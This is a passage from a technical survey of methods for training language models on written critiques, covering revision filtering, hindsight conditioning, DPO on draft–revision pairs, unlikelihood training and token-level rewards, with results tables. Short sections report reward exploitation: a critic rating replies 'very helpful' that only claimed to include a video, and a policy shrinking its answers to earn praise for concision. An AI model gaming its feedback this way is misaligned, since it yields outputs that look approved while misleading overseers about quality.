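When a model is trained to imitate revisions, it doesn't matter much whether the critique caused a good revision, since the training target is the same either way. But if it didn't, the annotator's time was wasted, because a prompt such as "improve this answer" could have produced the same data. A trainer who runs that prompt first can save human critiques for the faults that remain.

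A revision that doesn't fix the fault is more harmful, because training on it makes the faulty output more likely. In the summary experiment, 42.6% of the selected revisions didn't address the main point of the critique. If the rate was similar on the training posts, more than 2,000 of the 5,000 training targets had this problem. Many of those revisions may still have been better than the drafts in other ways, which would help explain why ILF improved the model.

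The worst case is a wrong critique that turns a good draft into a bad revision, because training on the draft would have been better. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by asking for critiques only of programs that had failed their tests, but the summary annotators had to name a shortcoming in every draft, even good ones.

When the output can be tested reliably, such as with unit tests for code, filtering removes most of these bad revisions. The critiques that the reviser failed to use are lost with them, so the training dataset is smaller.

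Without such a test, the trainer usually has to ask another model to judge the revision. Asking whether the revision follows the critique filters out those that ignored it, but also rewards revisions that followed bad advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* instead used a judge that compared the draft and the revision without seeing the critique, and kept the revision only if the judge preferred it. This gives some protection against bad critiques, but the judge may miss improvements that a good critique led to.

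Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured that second weakness. They selected cases in which the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision written without feedback had not. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro only the request and the two revisions, and it should have preferred the one written with feedback every time.

| Feedback and reviser | Judge chose the revision that resolved the problem |
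|---|---|
| Real users, Gemini 3 Flash | 34% |
| Real users, Qwen3-8B | 54% |
| Model-written, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% |
| Model-written, Qwen3-8B | 80.9% |

The remaining cases include ties as well as wrong choices. For real users' comments, some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because people agreed poorly with the original decisions about which problems had been resolved. The planted errors are better evidence, and they show the same weakness. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% on problems it could fix only with feedback.

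Such a filter could therefore discard many of the revisions that add information the model lacked. It would tend to keep stylistic improvements and changes the judge could have suggested itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more substantive changes and fewer stylistic ones, and that their judge tended to prefer the stylistic changes.

The problem may be smaller when the judge compares a revision with the draft it came from. When two answers differed only in the planted error, the judge chose the correct one at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in wording, length and organisation, as a draft and a full rewrite usually do. Asking the reviser to change as little as possible should therefore make filtering more reliable, although these experiments didn't test that.

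A judge that sees the draft, the critique and the revision together can check whether the fault was real, whether the reviser followed the advice and whether that part of the answer improved. To tell whether the critique was necessary for the improvement, the judge also needs a second revision written without it. A trainer can decide whether a revision is good enough to imitate without this comparison, but needs it to decide whether collecting more critiques is worth the money.

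An irrelevant critique doesn't harm ILF if the reviser ignores it, because the final training example doesn't include the critique. But it can do harm when it stays in the training prompt. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce corrected answers from the problem, its own first answer and a critique by a stronger model. They then tested it with only the problem in the prompt. In one comparison, they changed only the critiques and kept the same 10,000 or so first answers and corrected answers. The model solved 31.7% of the problems in AMC23, a mathematics competition, when trained with relevant critiques, 26.7% with a fixed generic comment, and 18.3% with critiques taken from other problems.

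## Can a model learn by conditioning on feedback instead of revising?

Hindsight conditioning can train a model on even the worst drafts without revising them. The model learns to produce each draft from a prompt that includes the draft's feedback. When the model is later used, the prompt includes favourable feedback. Refine-then-imitate training needs a reviser to repair a faulty draft before the model can learn from it.

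The feedback text in the main experiments came from templates, automatic scorers and language models, not from people, and most of it was much less specific than a critique.

### Relabelling a failure

The idea comes from reinforcement learning for agents that receive a goal with each task. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a mark on a table. An untrained arm almost never succeeds. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an agent that never reaches its goal receives the same reward of −1 at every step and learns nothing from the attempt. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, changes the goal after the attempt. If the block stopped 10 cm to the left of the mark, the arm's movements are a successful example of pushing a block to that spot.

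*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that relabelling creates an implicit curriculum. The first relabelled goals are easy enough to reach with random movements, and later ones come closer to the intended goals as the agent improves.

The method assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function gives the goal any state achieves, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026). For the robot, this function could read off the block's position. For text, a critic fills this role by reading an output and supplying the feedback. A program that received the comment "this sums every element" is then a valid example of a program that earns it. But a critic can be wrong about a program much more easily than a sensor can be wrong about a block's position.

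For the earlier task of summing every other element of a list, the two kinds of training look like this:

| | Refine-then-imitate training | Hindsight conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | The task | The task and "this sums every element instead of every other one" |
| Training target | The revision, `sum(lst[::2])` | The draft, `sum(lst)` |
| Prompt in use | A new task | A new task and "this is correct and clear" |

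Conditioning on feedback changes the loss from −log π(y* | x) to −log π(y₀ | x, f), where x is the prompt, y* the selected revision, y₀ the draft and f the feedback. Because the feedback is part of the input, the model has to learn which features of an output go with which words in the feedback. It also has to generalise, because it is conditioned on praise when used, while many of its training examples pair criticism with faulty work.

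### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) put two outputs in each training sequence so that the model could compare them. A typical sequence contains a question, the word "Bad", a poor answer, the word "Good" and a better answer. Some templates put the better answer first. After training, the model is prompted with the question and "Good".

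The loss covers the answer tokens but not the feedback words, because training the model to write feedback would interfere with its answers. The published formula includes both answers, but the accompanying text says the loss is averaged over the last one. If only the last answer counts, the model always has another answer in its context during training, which it won't have in use.

The two answers in a preference dataset are often very similar, so the model could reduce its loss by copying the first one. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens. They also kept training on some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities.

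They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family. The training data came from existing collections of human comparisons, covering summaries, answers to questions and chatbot conversations. For the evaluation, they hired 75 people to compare Chain of Hindsight with other methods trained on the same collections:

| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight / other method / tie | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight / other method / tie |
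|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | 44.0% / 28.2% / 27.9% | 39.4% / 19.1% / 41.5% |
| Fine-tuning on single outputs with a label in front | 42.3% / 29.6% / 28.2% | 36.8% / 22.1% / 41.0% |
| RLHF | 45.3% / 30.8% / 24.0% | 36.9% / 23.4% / 39.8% |

The second row is the most informative about the method because it suggests that seeing two outputs together helps more than seeing each with its own label. The comparison with RLHF depends on how well Liu and colleagues trained their own RLHF model, though they report tuning it carefully. Chain of Hindsight also needed a fairly large model to outperform the other methods. At the smaller sizes, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on summaries.

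None of this tests written critiques. People judged which output was better, and software turned their judgements into phrases such as "a bad summary is" or "you are a disrespectful and biased assistant". The second phrase could appear before a polite reply that somebody merely liked less than another. The phrases indicate only the output's rank, so each sequence contains essentially the same information as a preference label.

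In one comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced the more varied phrases with plain good and bad labels. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with the varied phrases 15.1% of the time, preferred those from the model trained with the plain labels 10.6% of the time, and rated the other 74.3% as ties. (These figures are from the results table; the paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) The difference is small, and because the comparison varied only the wording of a label, it can't show how much a description of the actual fault would have helped.

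### One output at a time

Several related methods use single outputs, each with its own label. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of these to hindsight experience replay and treats the instruction as the goal. The model answers reasoning questions, and a script rewrites each instruction to match whether the answer was correct. The model then trains on its own answers paired with the rewritten instructions. An extra loss term makes an answer less likely under instructions it doesn't fit, since the model could otherwise learn to ignore the instruction.

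On 12 reasoning tasks, this method beat PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, by 11.2% and beat imitation of correct answers alone by 32.6%. The second comparison suggests that labelled failures are useful, although the extra loss terms may account for part of the gain.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied labels from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on web text or Python code, and put a good or bad marker before every sentence or line based on automatic scores, such as those from a classifier for toxic comments. With the good marker in the prompt, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The labelled model's text also scored lower for toxicity than that of a model trained without the worst-scoring documents,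 so keeping and marking the bad text had some benefit. For Python style errors, removing bad files worked better.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) came closer to using critiques. Its method, ALT, repeatedly samples outputs, collects feedback on them and trains the model to produce each output given its feedback. After the first round, the sampling prompt always includes the most favourable feedback phrase.

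In the ALT toxicity experiment, the researchers scored GPT-2's continuations with Google's Perspective API and turned the scores into five phrases, from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity". They then asked for the lowest level and recorded the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt. These scores averaged 0.082 for ALT and 0.148 for Quark, an earlier method that represents score levels with new tokens instead of words. Phrases the model already understood therefore seem to have worked better than arbitrary symbols with much the same information.

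Lloret and colleagues also report 62% less toxicity than PPO, but this comparison is less reliable because they took the PPO figure from earlier work, and the API has changed since. The same Quark model scored 0.196 in the earlier work and 0.148 when they retested it.

For summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model scored the outputs, and the feedback phrases ranged from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's 50% of the time, and Quark's to PPO's 36%. ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with PPO's 116,000, but it generated 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on 10 of them.

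In the experiment most relevant to critiques, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form feedback on the summaries. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model only 51% of the time. Lloret and colleagues suspect the feedback was too inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary. The variety of the comments may also have made learning harder. The model can learn what summaries labeled "Excellent" have in common because there are thousands of them, but a comment about one missing detail may appear only once.

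### The feedback-conditional policy

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive hindsight conditioning from probability theory and add a second stage of training. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

Let π₀(y | x) be the starting model, and let p(f | x, y) be the probability that a critic responds to output y with feedback f. By Bayes' rule, the outputs that receive feedback f have this distribution:

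P(y | x, f) = π₀(y | x) · p(f | x, y) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) · p(f | x, y′)

The sum is over all possible outputs y′. Suppose the starting model writes only three programs for the list task, and the feedback we want is "correct and clear":

| Program | Starting probability | Probability of the praise | Product | Probability given the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sum(lst)` | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 7% |
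| `sum(lst[1::2])` | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 10% |
| `sum(lst[::2])` | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 82% |

A model that matched this posterior would write the correct program 82% of the time when asked for praise, up from 10%.

Sampling from the posterior directly is hard because the critic responds only to a finished output, so it can't guide the choice of each token. The posterior is also the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is log p(f | x, y), which is an instance of the result from Korbak, Perez and Buckley. But that reward is usually unknown, because a person who writes a comment doesn't state how likely they were to write it.

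Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the feedback that the starting model's outputs receive:

E_f [ KL( P(y | x, f) ‖ π(y | x, f) ) ] = constant − E_f E_{y ~ P(y | x, f)} [ log π(y | x, f) ]

Here E means an average, and the constant doesn't depend on the model π in training. As written, the last term requires drawing a comment first and then an output that fits it. But the joint probability of an output and a comment is the same in either order:

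P(f | x) · P(y | x, f) = π₀(y | x) · p(f | x, y)

We can therefore draw an output from the starting model and ask the critic for a comment. The quantity to maximise becomes:

E_{y ~ π₀} E_{f ~ p(f | x, y)} [ log π(y | x, f) ]

Conditioning on feedback uses maximum likelihood, the same objective as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the feedback added to the prompt. It doesn't require calculating p(f | x, y) or sorting comments into good and bad. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the model learns the exact posterior over responses for every comment that can occur in the data.

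This argument has fewer gaps than the derivation of ILF, which has to assume that a reviser is equally likely to write every revision. Here the samples already come from the right distribution. But the posterior only reweights what the starting model can write, whereas an ILF reviser can use a critique to write something new.

If the critic praises every correct output and no incorrect ones, the posterior given praise is the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct outputs, has the same target, so the first stage has no advantage in theory. Written feedback can improve on this only if it conveys more than whether an output is correct, or if learning from bad outputs helps the model generalise.

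The second stage is online, meaning that the model learns from new outputs it generates during training:

1. Choose a favourable comment f⁺ from a pool.
2. Generate an output with f⁺ in the prompt.
3. Ask the critic for a new comment f on that output.
4. Train the model to produce the output given f, the comment it actually received.

If the model writes a faulty program in response to "correct and clear", the fourth step pairs that program with criticism instead. Programs that earn the praise become more likely when the prompt asks for that praise. In an ideal version with a single favourable comment, every round multiplies each output's probability by p(f⁺ | x, y) again and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, one online round would raise the correct program's probability from 82% to 99%.

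### Results with a model as critic

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with feedback from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that could see the correct final answer. For each answer, GPT-5-nano wrote an imitation of a casual user's reaction, a reviewer's summary and a score out of 10. The main experiments used the reviewer's summary. They instructed GPT-5-nano to describe the answer only with adjectives and adverbs, and not to say where the answer went wrong or how to improve it. It typically described an answer as correct and clear, or as incoherent and incomplete.

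They compared the method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that measures each output's score against the average for a group of outputs from the same prompt. GPT-5-nano provided the numerical scores for GRPO.

| Training | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests | Average accuracy, three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
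| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The first stage did slightly worse than rejection sampling, and both stages together did about as well as the best GRPO version. The leads of 0.3 points are too small to mean much. The 38.7% on mathematics also came from a setting with four updates per batch of new outputs. With one update per batch, a smaller batch size and otherwise similar settings, the average was 35.3%.

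Most of these tests measured only whether the final answer was right, so any information in the comments beyond a score had little chance to help.

Luo and colleagues say their method works without verifiers or data filtering. In this experiment, though, they discarded problems that the model answered correctly all eight times or incorrectly all eight times, then took one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the pool of favourable comments. The method may not need these steps, but the results don't show how well it works without them.

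Vague feedback was still useful. With the imitation user comments, which might only say that an answer was confusing, the average on mathematics was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer comments in the same setting. With the same user comments, the average for critique fine-tuning, a related method that trains the model to write the feedback instead of the answer, fell to 9.1%, far below the untrained model's.

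### Asking for praise that was rare in training

When the starting model rarely writes a good output, its training data will contain little praise. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to compensate. They compare this to how an image generator trained on captions about bananas and captions about surfers can draw a banana surfing. Similarly, a model trained on feedback such as "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" might produce something correct and concise.

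The model learned to respond to the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the first-stage model scored 68.5% when prompted for answers that would earn full praise and 17.1% when prompted for answers that would earn severe criticism, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. Asking for bad work lowered the score about ten times as much as asking for good work raised it, presumably because ruining a solution is easier than finding one.

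This doesn't test what happens when praise is rare, because half of the answers in the first-stage data were correct. Luo and colleagues discarded the problems where praise would have been absent. In the ILF code experiments, by contrast, the model had always failed the training problems. Hindsight conditioning has no correct answers to such problems to learn from, so it has to rely on what the model learned from other problems.

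The derivation gives no guarantee here either, since maximum likelihood determines the model's behaviour only for feedback that occurs in the data. If the starting model writes a good output once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 samples have less than a 10% chance of including one, and a critic can't praise an output that nobody has generated. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would remove every output with a certain combination of good qualities from the training data, then ask the model for that combination.

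Repeated sampling could help if the feedback distinguishes degrees of success, much as hindsight experience replay moves from easy goals to harder ones. ALT's dialogue experiment offers some support. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each reply with one of four phrases, and the share of "Harmless and very helpful" replies rose by 49% over 20 rounds. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the results, so the improvement may partly reflect its biases.

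The final ALT model had also largely stopped responding to the requested feedback. When Lloret and colleagues asked it for "Harmful" replies instead, the share of harmful replies rose only from 11.6% to 15.1%, and the share that were harmless and very helpful fell only from 65.1% to 60.0%. They attribute this to always sampling with the same favourable phrase. It is good for a chatbot to stay harmless even when asked for harmful replies, but a model that hardly responds to the phrase is unlikely to produce new combinations of qualities when asked.

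### What earns the praise

The term p(f | x, y) describes the critic's feedback, which may not reflect the quality of the output. In some of ALT's dialogues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated replies as very helpful when they only offered to help or claimed to include a video. A model trained on these labels learns to associate "very helpful" with such replies.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a policy exploits a flawed reward, and replacing the numerical reward with written feedback doesn't remove it. Luo and colleagues say their method avoids such exploitation, citing as evidence that its accuracy stayed high while its GPT-5-nano scores remained below GRPO's. But GRPO was about as accurate on mathematics, so its higher scores didn't come with lower accuracy there.

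Luo and colleagues' method had a similar failure. When the pool of favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers became shorter and shorter during the online stage, and training became unstable. Short answers earned comments about concision, which made short answers still more likely the next time the prompt asked for concision. A possible reason is that the ideal version of the online stage multiplies by p(f⁺ | x, y) in every round, which favours whatever makes the comment more likely, including features much easier to produce than a correct solution. After they removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer.

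Even accurate feedback may teach the model a correlate of quality instead of its cause. In another MATH500 test, the prompt asked for an answer that would be described as correct and clear but slightly verbose, with superfluous code. Accuracy was 53.9%, 14.6 points lower than when the prompt asked for an answer that would get full praise, although both comments called the answer correct. The model may have learned that answers containing code were more often wrong. That would fit its use of code in 55.6% of answers when the prompt asked for severe criticism and 22.7% when it asked for full praise. Writing the code could also have caused some of the errors, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

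A critique that named the exact fault might help the model find its cause. "This sums every element instead of every other one" points to the missing slice, while "incoherent and incomplete" could refer to almost anything. But the templates in Chain of Hindsight couldn't name faults, GPT-5-nano was told not to locate them, and ALT's attempt with free-form comments failed. These studies therefore provide little evidence that a model can learn by conditioning on detailed critiques, and none about critiques written by people.

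Detailed critiques would also be harder to use after training. A critic can name the fault in a draft, but nobody knows in advance which faults to rule out in an answer to a new question, so the prompt has to ask for something general like "correct and clear". The model must then infer that a correct answer to this task involves slicing the list. ILF avoids that step because its training target is the corrected program.

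## How are critiques turned into preference pairs, negative targets and rewards?

A critique can be converted into several forms that standard training methods accept, and some keep more of its information than others. A preference pair made from a draft and its revision keeps the repair that the critique led to. A penalty or reward on particular words keeps the location of the fault, while a score for the whole output keeps neither. All of these conversions can make the fault less likely, whereas ILF discards the faulty draft and hindsight conditioning trains the model to reproduce it.

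### Draft and revision as a preference pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on pairs of outputs. With the revision y⁺ as the preferred output and the draft y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

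The DPO loss comes from RLHF. Under a KL penalty, the best policy π* satisfies r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with the Z terms canceling because both outputs answer the same prompt. Developers therefore don't need to train a separate reward model.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the revision's probability and halving the draft's lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the revision's probability and cutting the draft's to an eighth also lowers it to 0.63, because the loss depends only on the revision's ratio divided by the draft's, which is 4 in both cases.

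Any difference between the two texts can widen that gap. If a reviser fixes the fault named in the critique but also makes the answer longer and more formal, the policy can lower its loss by writing long, formal answers, even if it keeps making the original mistake.

A small edit leaves fewer irrelevant differences between the draft and the revision. The draft `sum(lst)` and the revision `sum(lst[::2])` begin with the same tokens, whose probabilities are the same in both programs and cancel in the loss. Only the edit and the text after it affect training, so the pair still shows where the fault was even though it doesn't include the critique.

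D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this with model-written revisions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer without a separate written critique, under instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. The researchers compared training on these pairs of original and revised answers with training on three other kinds of pair for the same prompts. They tested each trained model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45%.

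| Preferred answer / rejected answer | Average edit distance | Best change with DPO | Best change with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision / Llama's draft | 1,108 characters | +0.55 points | +7.65 points |
| Better / worse of two Llama answers | 1,258 characters | +4.00 points | +4.65 points |
| Better / worse of two answers by other models | 1,203 characters | +1.10 points | +0.80 points |
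| GPT-4-turbo's own answer / Llama's draft | 1,607 characters | −5.00 points | −1.70 points |

APO-zero is an alternative to DPO. Its loss is −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the DPO loss's terms for the revision and the draft, each including the factor β. This loss reaches its minimum only if the revision becomes more likely and the draft less likely, whereas widening the gap between r⁺ and r⁻ is enough to minimize the DPO loss.

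The first and last rows are the best evidence for small edits. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer in both, but training on its revisions improved performance, while training on its independent answers reduced it. Fine-tuning on the revisions alone gained only 0.65 points, so the drafts helped a lot with APO-zero but not with plain DPO.

The evidence that revisions work better than ordinary pairs is weaker. The 7.65-point gain is from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, and the average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, DPO did about as well with pairs of Llama answers as with revisions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model as the judge and adjusts for answer length, the best model trained on pairs of Llama answers beat the best one trained on revisions.

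The edits were also much larger than necessary. In one example, the revision correctly changed the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO on the revisions made the model's answers 966 characters longer on average.

### When similar pairs cause trouble

Training on small edits can make the revision less likely along with the draft. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both outputs towards zero. If a model has similar internal representations of the draft and the revision, an update that lowers the draft's probability can also lower the revision's. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves a connection between similar representations and this problem, but its experiments show that edit distance alone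 is a poor predictor of when it will occur.

The lost probability goes to other outputs, and on a mathematics problem most of those are wrong. This may explain why several studies found that DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning, according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026).

One remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, cites this protection as a reason for choosing DPO-Positive over plain DPO. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) instead changes how the loss treats the rejected program. Its pairs come from successive versions of a program during debugging, so most of their tokens are identical, and a mask focuses the loss on the tokens responsible for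 the error.

### Later pairs from revisions

In the most relevant test with human critics, CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite each passage that annotators had marked and commented on. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 277 pairs of original responses and their final revisions worked better than training on 277 ordinary pairs of ranked responses. Training on pairs that differed by a single edit also worked better than training on the ranked pairs, though with a larger set of 1,303. Adding the intermediate versions to the original and final ones did not significantly improve results further. The researchers report that marking and commenting added little to the annotators' work.

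Revisions can also supply a preferred answer when the model has no good one. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a model attempts each mathematics problem twice. If only one attempt is right, the two form an ordinary preference pair. Ranking the model's own answers would be least useful when both are wrong, and in that case a corrected attempt becomes the preferred answer.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* repeats the process with model-written critiques. In each round, the current model writes the drafts and revisions, and a copy of it becomes the new π₀. Each DPO update therefore compares the policy with a recent version of itself.

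*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) takes the small-edit approach furthest. The prompt includes everything before the faulty passage, so a pair need only contain that passage and its replacement. The paper gives the DPO loss for such pairs but trains with a supervised loss on the replacement, and leaves a comparison of the two for future work.

### Making the criticised words less likely

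*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which removes the need for a reviser. CUT uses the critique to find the bad tokens in a draft, then trains the model to avoid them.

For a bad token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), which can't go below zero. It equals 0.92 at p = 0.6 and 0.05 at p = 0.05, so training concentrates on mistakes the model is likely to make. Reversing the usual loss, from −log p to log p, would be less stable because log p has no lower limit, so the model could always reduce it by making a rare token rarer still.

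To find the bad tokens, CUT compares two prompts for the same draft:

1. The model reads the task with the real critique f, under an instruction to write a response that fits the critique. Software records the probability of every token in the draft.
2. The model reads the task again with invented praise f⁺ in place of the critique, and software records the probabilities again.
3. A token counts as bad if p(yₜ | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) > λ · p(yₜ | x, f⁺, y₍<ₜ₎), where y₍<ₜ₎ is the draft up to that token and λ is 1.1 or 1.2.
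4. The bad tokens receive the unlikelihood loss, with a larger weight if the critique makes them very likely. All the other tokens receive the usual fine-tuning loss. Neither loss has the critique in its prompt.

Suppose the closing bracket in `sum(lst)` has a probability of 0.8 after "this sums every element" and 0.4 after "perfect". With λ = 1.1, the threshold is 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the bracket counts as bad. If `return` has a probability of 0.95 in both cases, it falls below its threshold of about 1.05 and counts as acceptable. The model then learns not to close the bracket there, but the loss doesn't train it to write `[::2]` instead.

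CUT also trains the model to produce faulty drafts when their critiques are in the prompt, as hindsight conditioning does, and good drafts when the prompt has no critique. This training should help the model connect critiques with the words they apply to, and the search for bad tokens depends on that connection.

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 1,317 examples from Shepherd, an existing collection of human feedback on responses to varied tasks. They trained LLaMA2-13b, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and its chat version, which had. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers on the AlpacaEval test with those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

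| Training | Win rate, base model | Win rate, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | 81.09% |
| Forward prediction | 7.11% | 33.21% |
| Hindsight conditioning | 10.22% | 36.67% |
| Imitating revisions | 4.01% | 79.31% |
| Draft–revision pairs with DPO | 3.11% | 83.22% |
| CUT | 61.06% | 90.73% |

Forward prediction here means training the model to write the response and then the feedback on it. Since this includes imitating every response in the data, imitation alone can't explain CUT's result with the base model. The two methods that used revisions were at a disadvantage with the base model, because it had to write the revisions and could barely follow an instruction. Both did much better with the chat model.

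CUT's advantage was also much smaller on summaries. Xu and colleagues trained on 10,827 human critiques of summaries and measured ROUGE, which counts wording overlap with a reference summary. The base model scored 39.9 after CUT and 38.5 after forward prediction. The very large gain on AlpacaEval may depend on the base model's poor starting point and GPT-4's preferences as a judge.

Several changes made CUT fail or reduced its benefit:

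- When the unlikelihood loss covered every token in a faulty response, training did not converge. Most of a bad response is usually normal text, and a model can't stop writing words like "the".
- Feedback that mostly praised the responses worked poorly, since CUT needs criticism to find bad tokens. New critiques from GPT-4 on the same responses gave better results.
- A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 GPT-4 critiques was not a very useful critic, although one trained on 5,000 raised the chat model's win rate by 4.17 points. When the researchers added Shepherd's mathematics and reasoning examples to a critic's training data, it produced comments such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100."
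- Stronger models had little to gain. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose only from 93.79% to 94.09%.

Xu and colleagues also ran five rounds in which GPT-4 criticised the chat model's own responses. The win rate reached 91.68% in the fourth round and fell to 90.68% in the fifth. They say the first round beat training on Shepherd's existing responses, but in their results table it is slightly behind, at 89.75% compared with 90.73%. The first round also used fewer critiques, so the comparison doesn't show whether feedback on a model's own mistakes is better.

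### Rewarding parts of an output

A critique may praise one phrase and fault another. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference) converts both kinds of comment into rewards for the phrases they refer to. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main experiments.

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique and quotes the phrases that the critique supports marking as good or bad. For a summary, it may quote up to two of each.
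2. Software finds the quoted phrases in the response. Each token in a good phrase receives a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase receives −1, and the rest receive 0.
3. The researchers fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these examples. It becomes a reward model that writes a critique and lists good and bad phrases without GPT-4o's help.
4. The policy writes new responses, the reward model criticises and marks them, and PPO updates the policy using the token rewards and a KL penalty.

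If δₜ is the reward for token t, the basic update follows this gradient:

Σ δₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

A step in this direction makes the good phrases more likely and the bad ones less likely. PPO then spreads some of each reward to earlier tokens, since an earlier word may have led to the mistake. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end of a response has only 36% of its weight at a token 20 places earlier. A reward given directly to that token keeps its full weight, about 2.8 times as much. Wang and colleagues describe this as making early credit assignment nearly three times as effective, but the calculation compares weights and doesn't measure how much better the policy learns.

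They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, Python programs and answers to general questions. All the trained models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code, average pass@1 | Questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| DPO | 22.4 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| ILF | 25.9 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| PPO with one score per response | 26.2 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
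| Text2Grad without critiques | 27.5 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 29.1 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

On summaries, Text2Grad started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, and it beat PPO by 2.9 points. The paper's text gives this margin as 6.7 points, but that is the margin over DPO. Each training step took 9–11% longer than with PPO, mainly because the reward model had to generate a critique.

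In the version without critiques, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the response or explaining its choices. On code, the resulting policy did worse than the starting model. The policy receives only numerical rewards in both versions, so the reasoning and critique must have helped by improving those rewards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critique from that of the reasoning before it.

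In a separate test on the Reddit posts, using human feedback for the phrase rewards gave a ROUGE-L score of 28.6, only 0.5 points lower than with GPT-4o's feedback and still higher than PPO's score. This is encouraging for developers who already have human comments, though the test covered only summaries.

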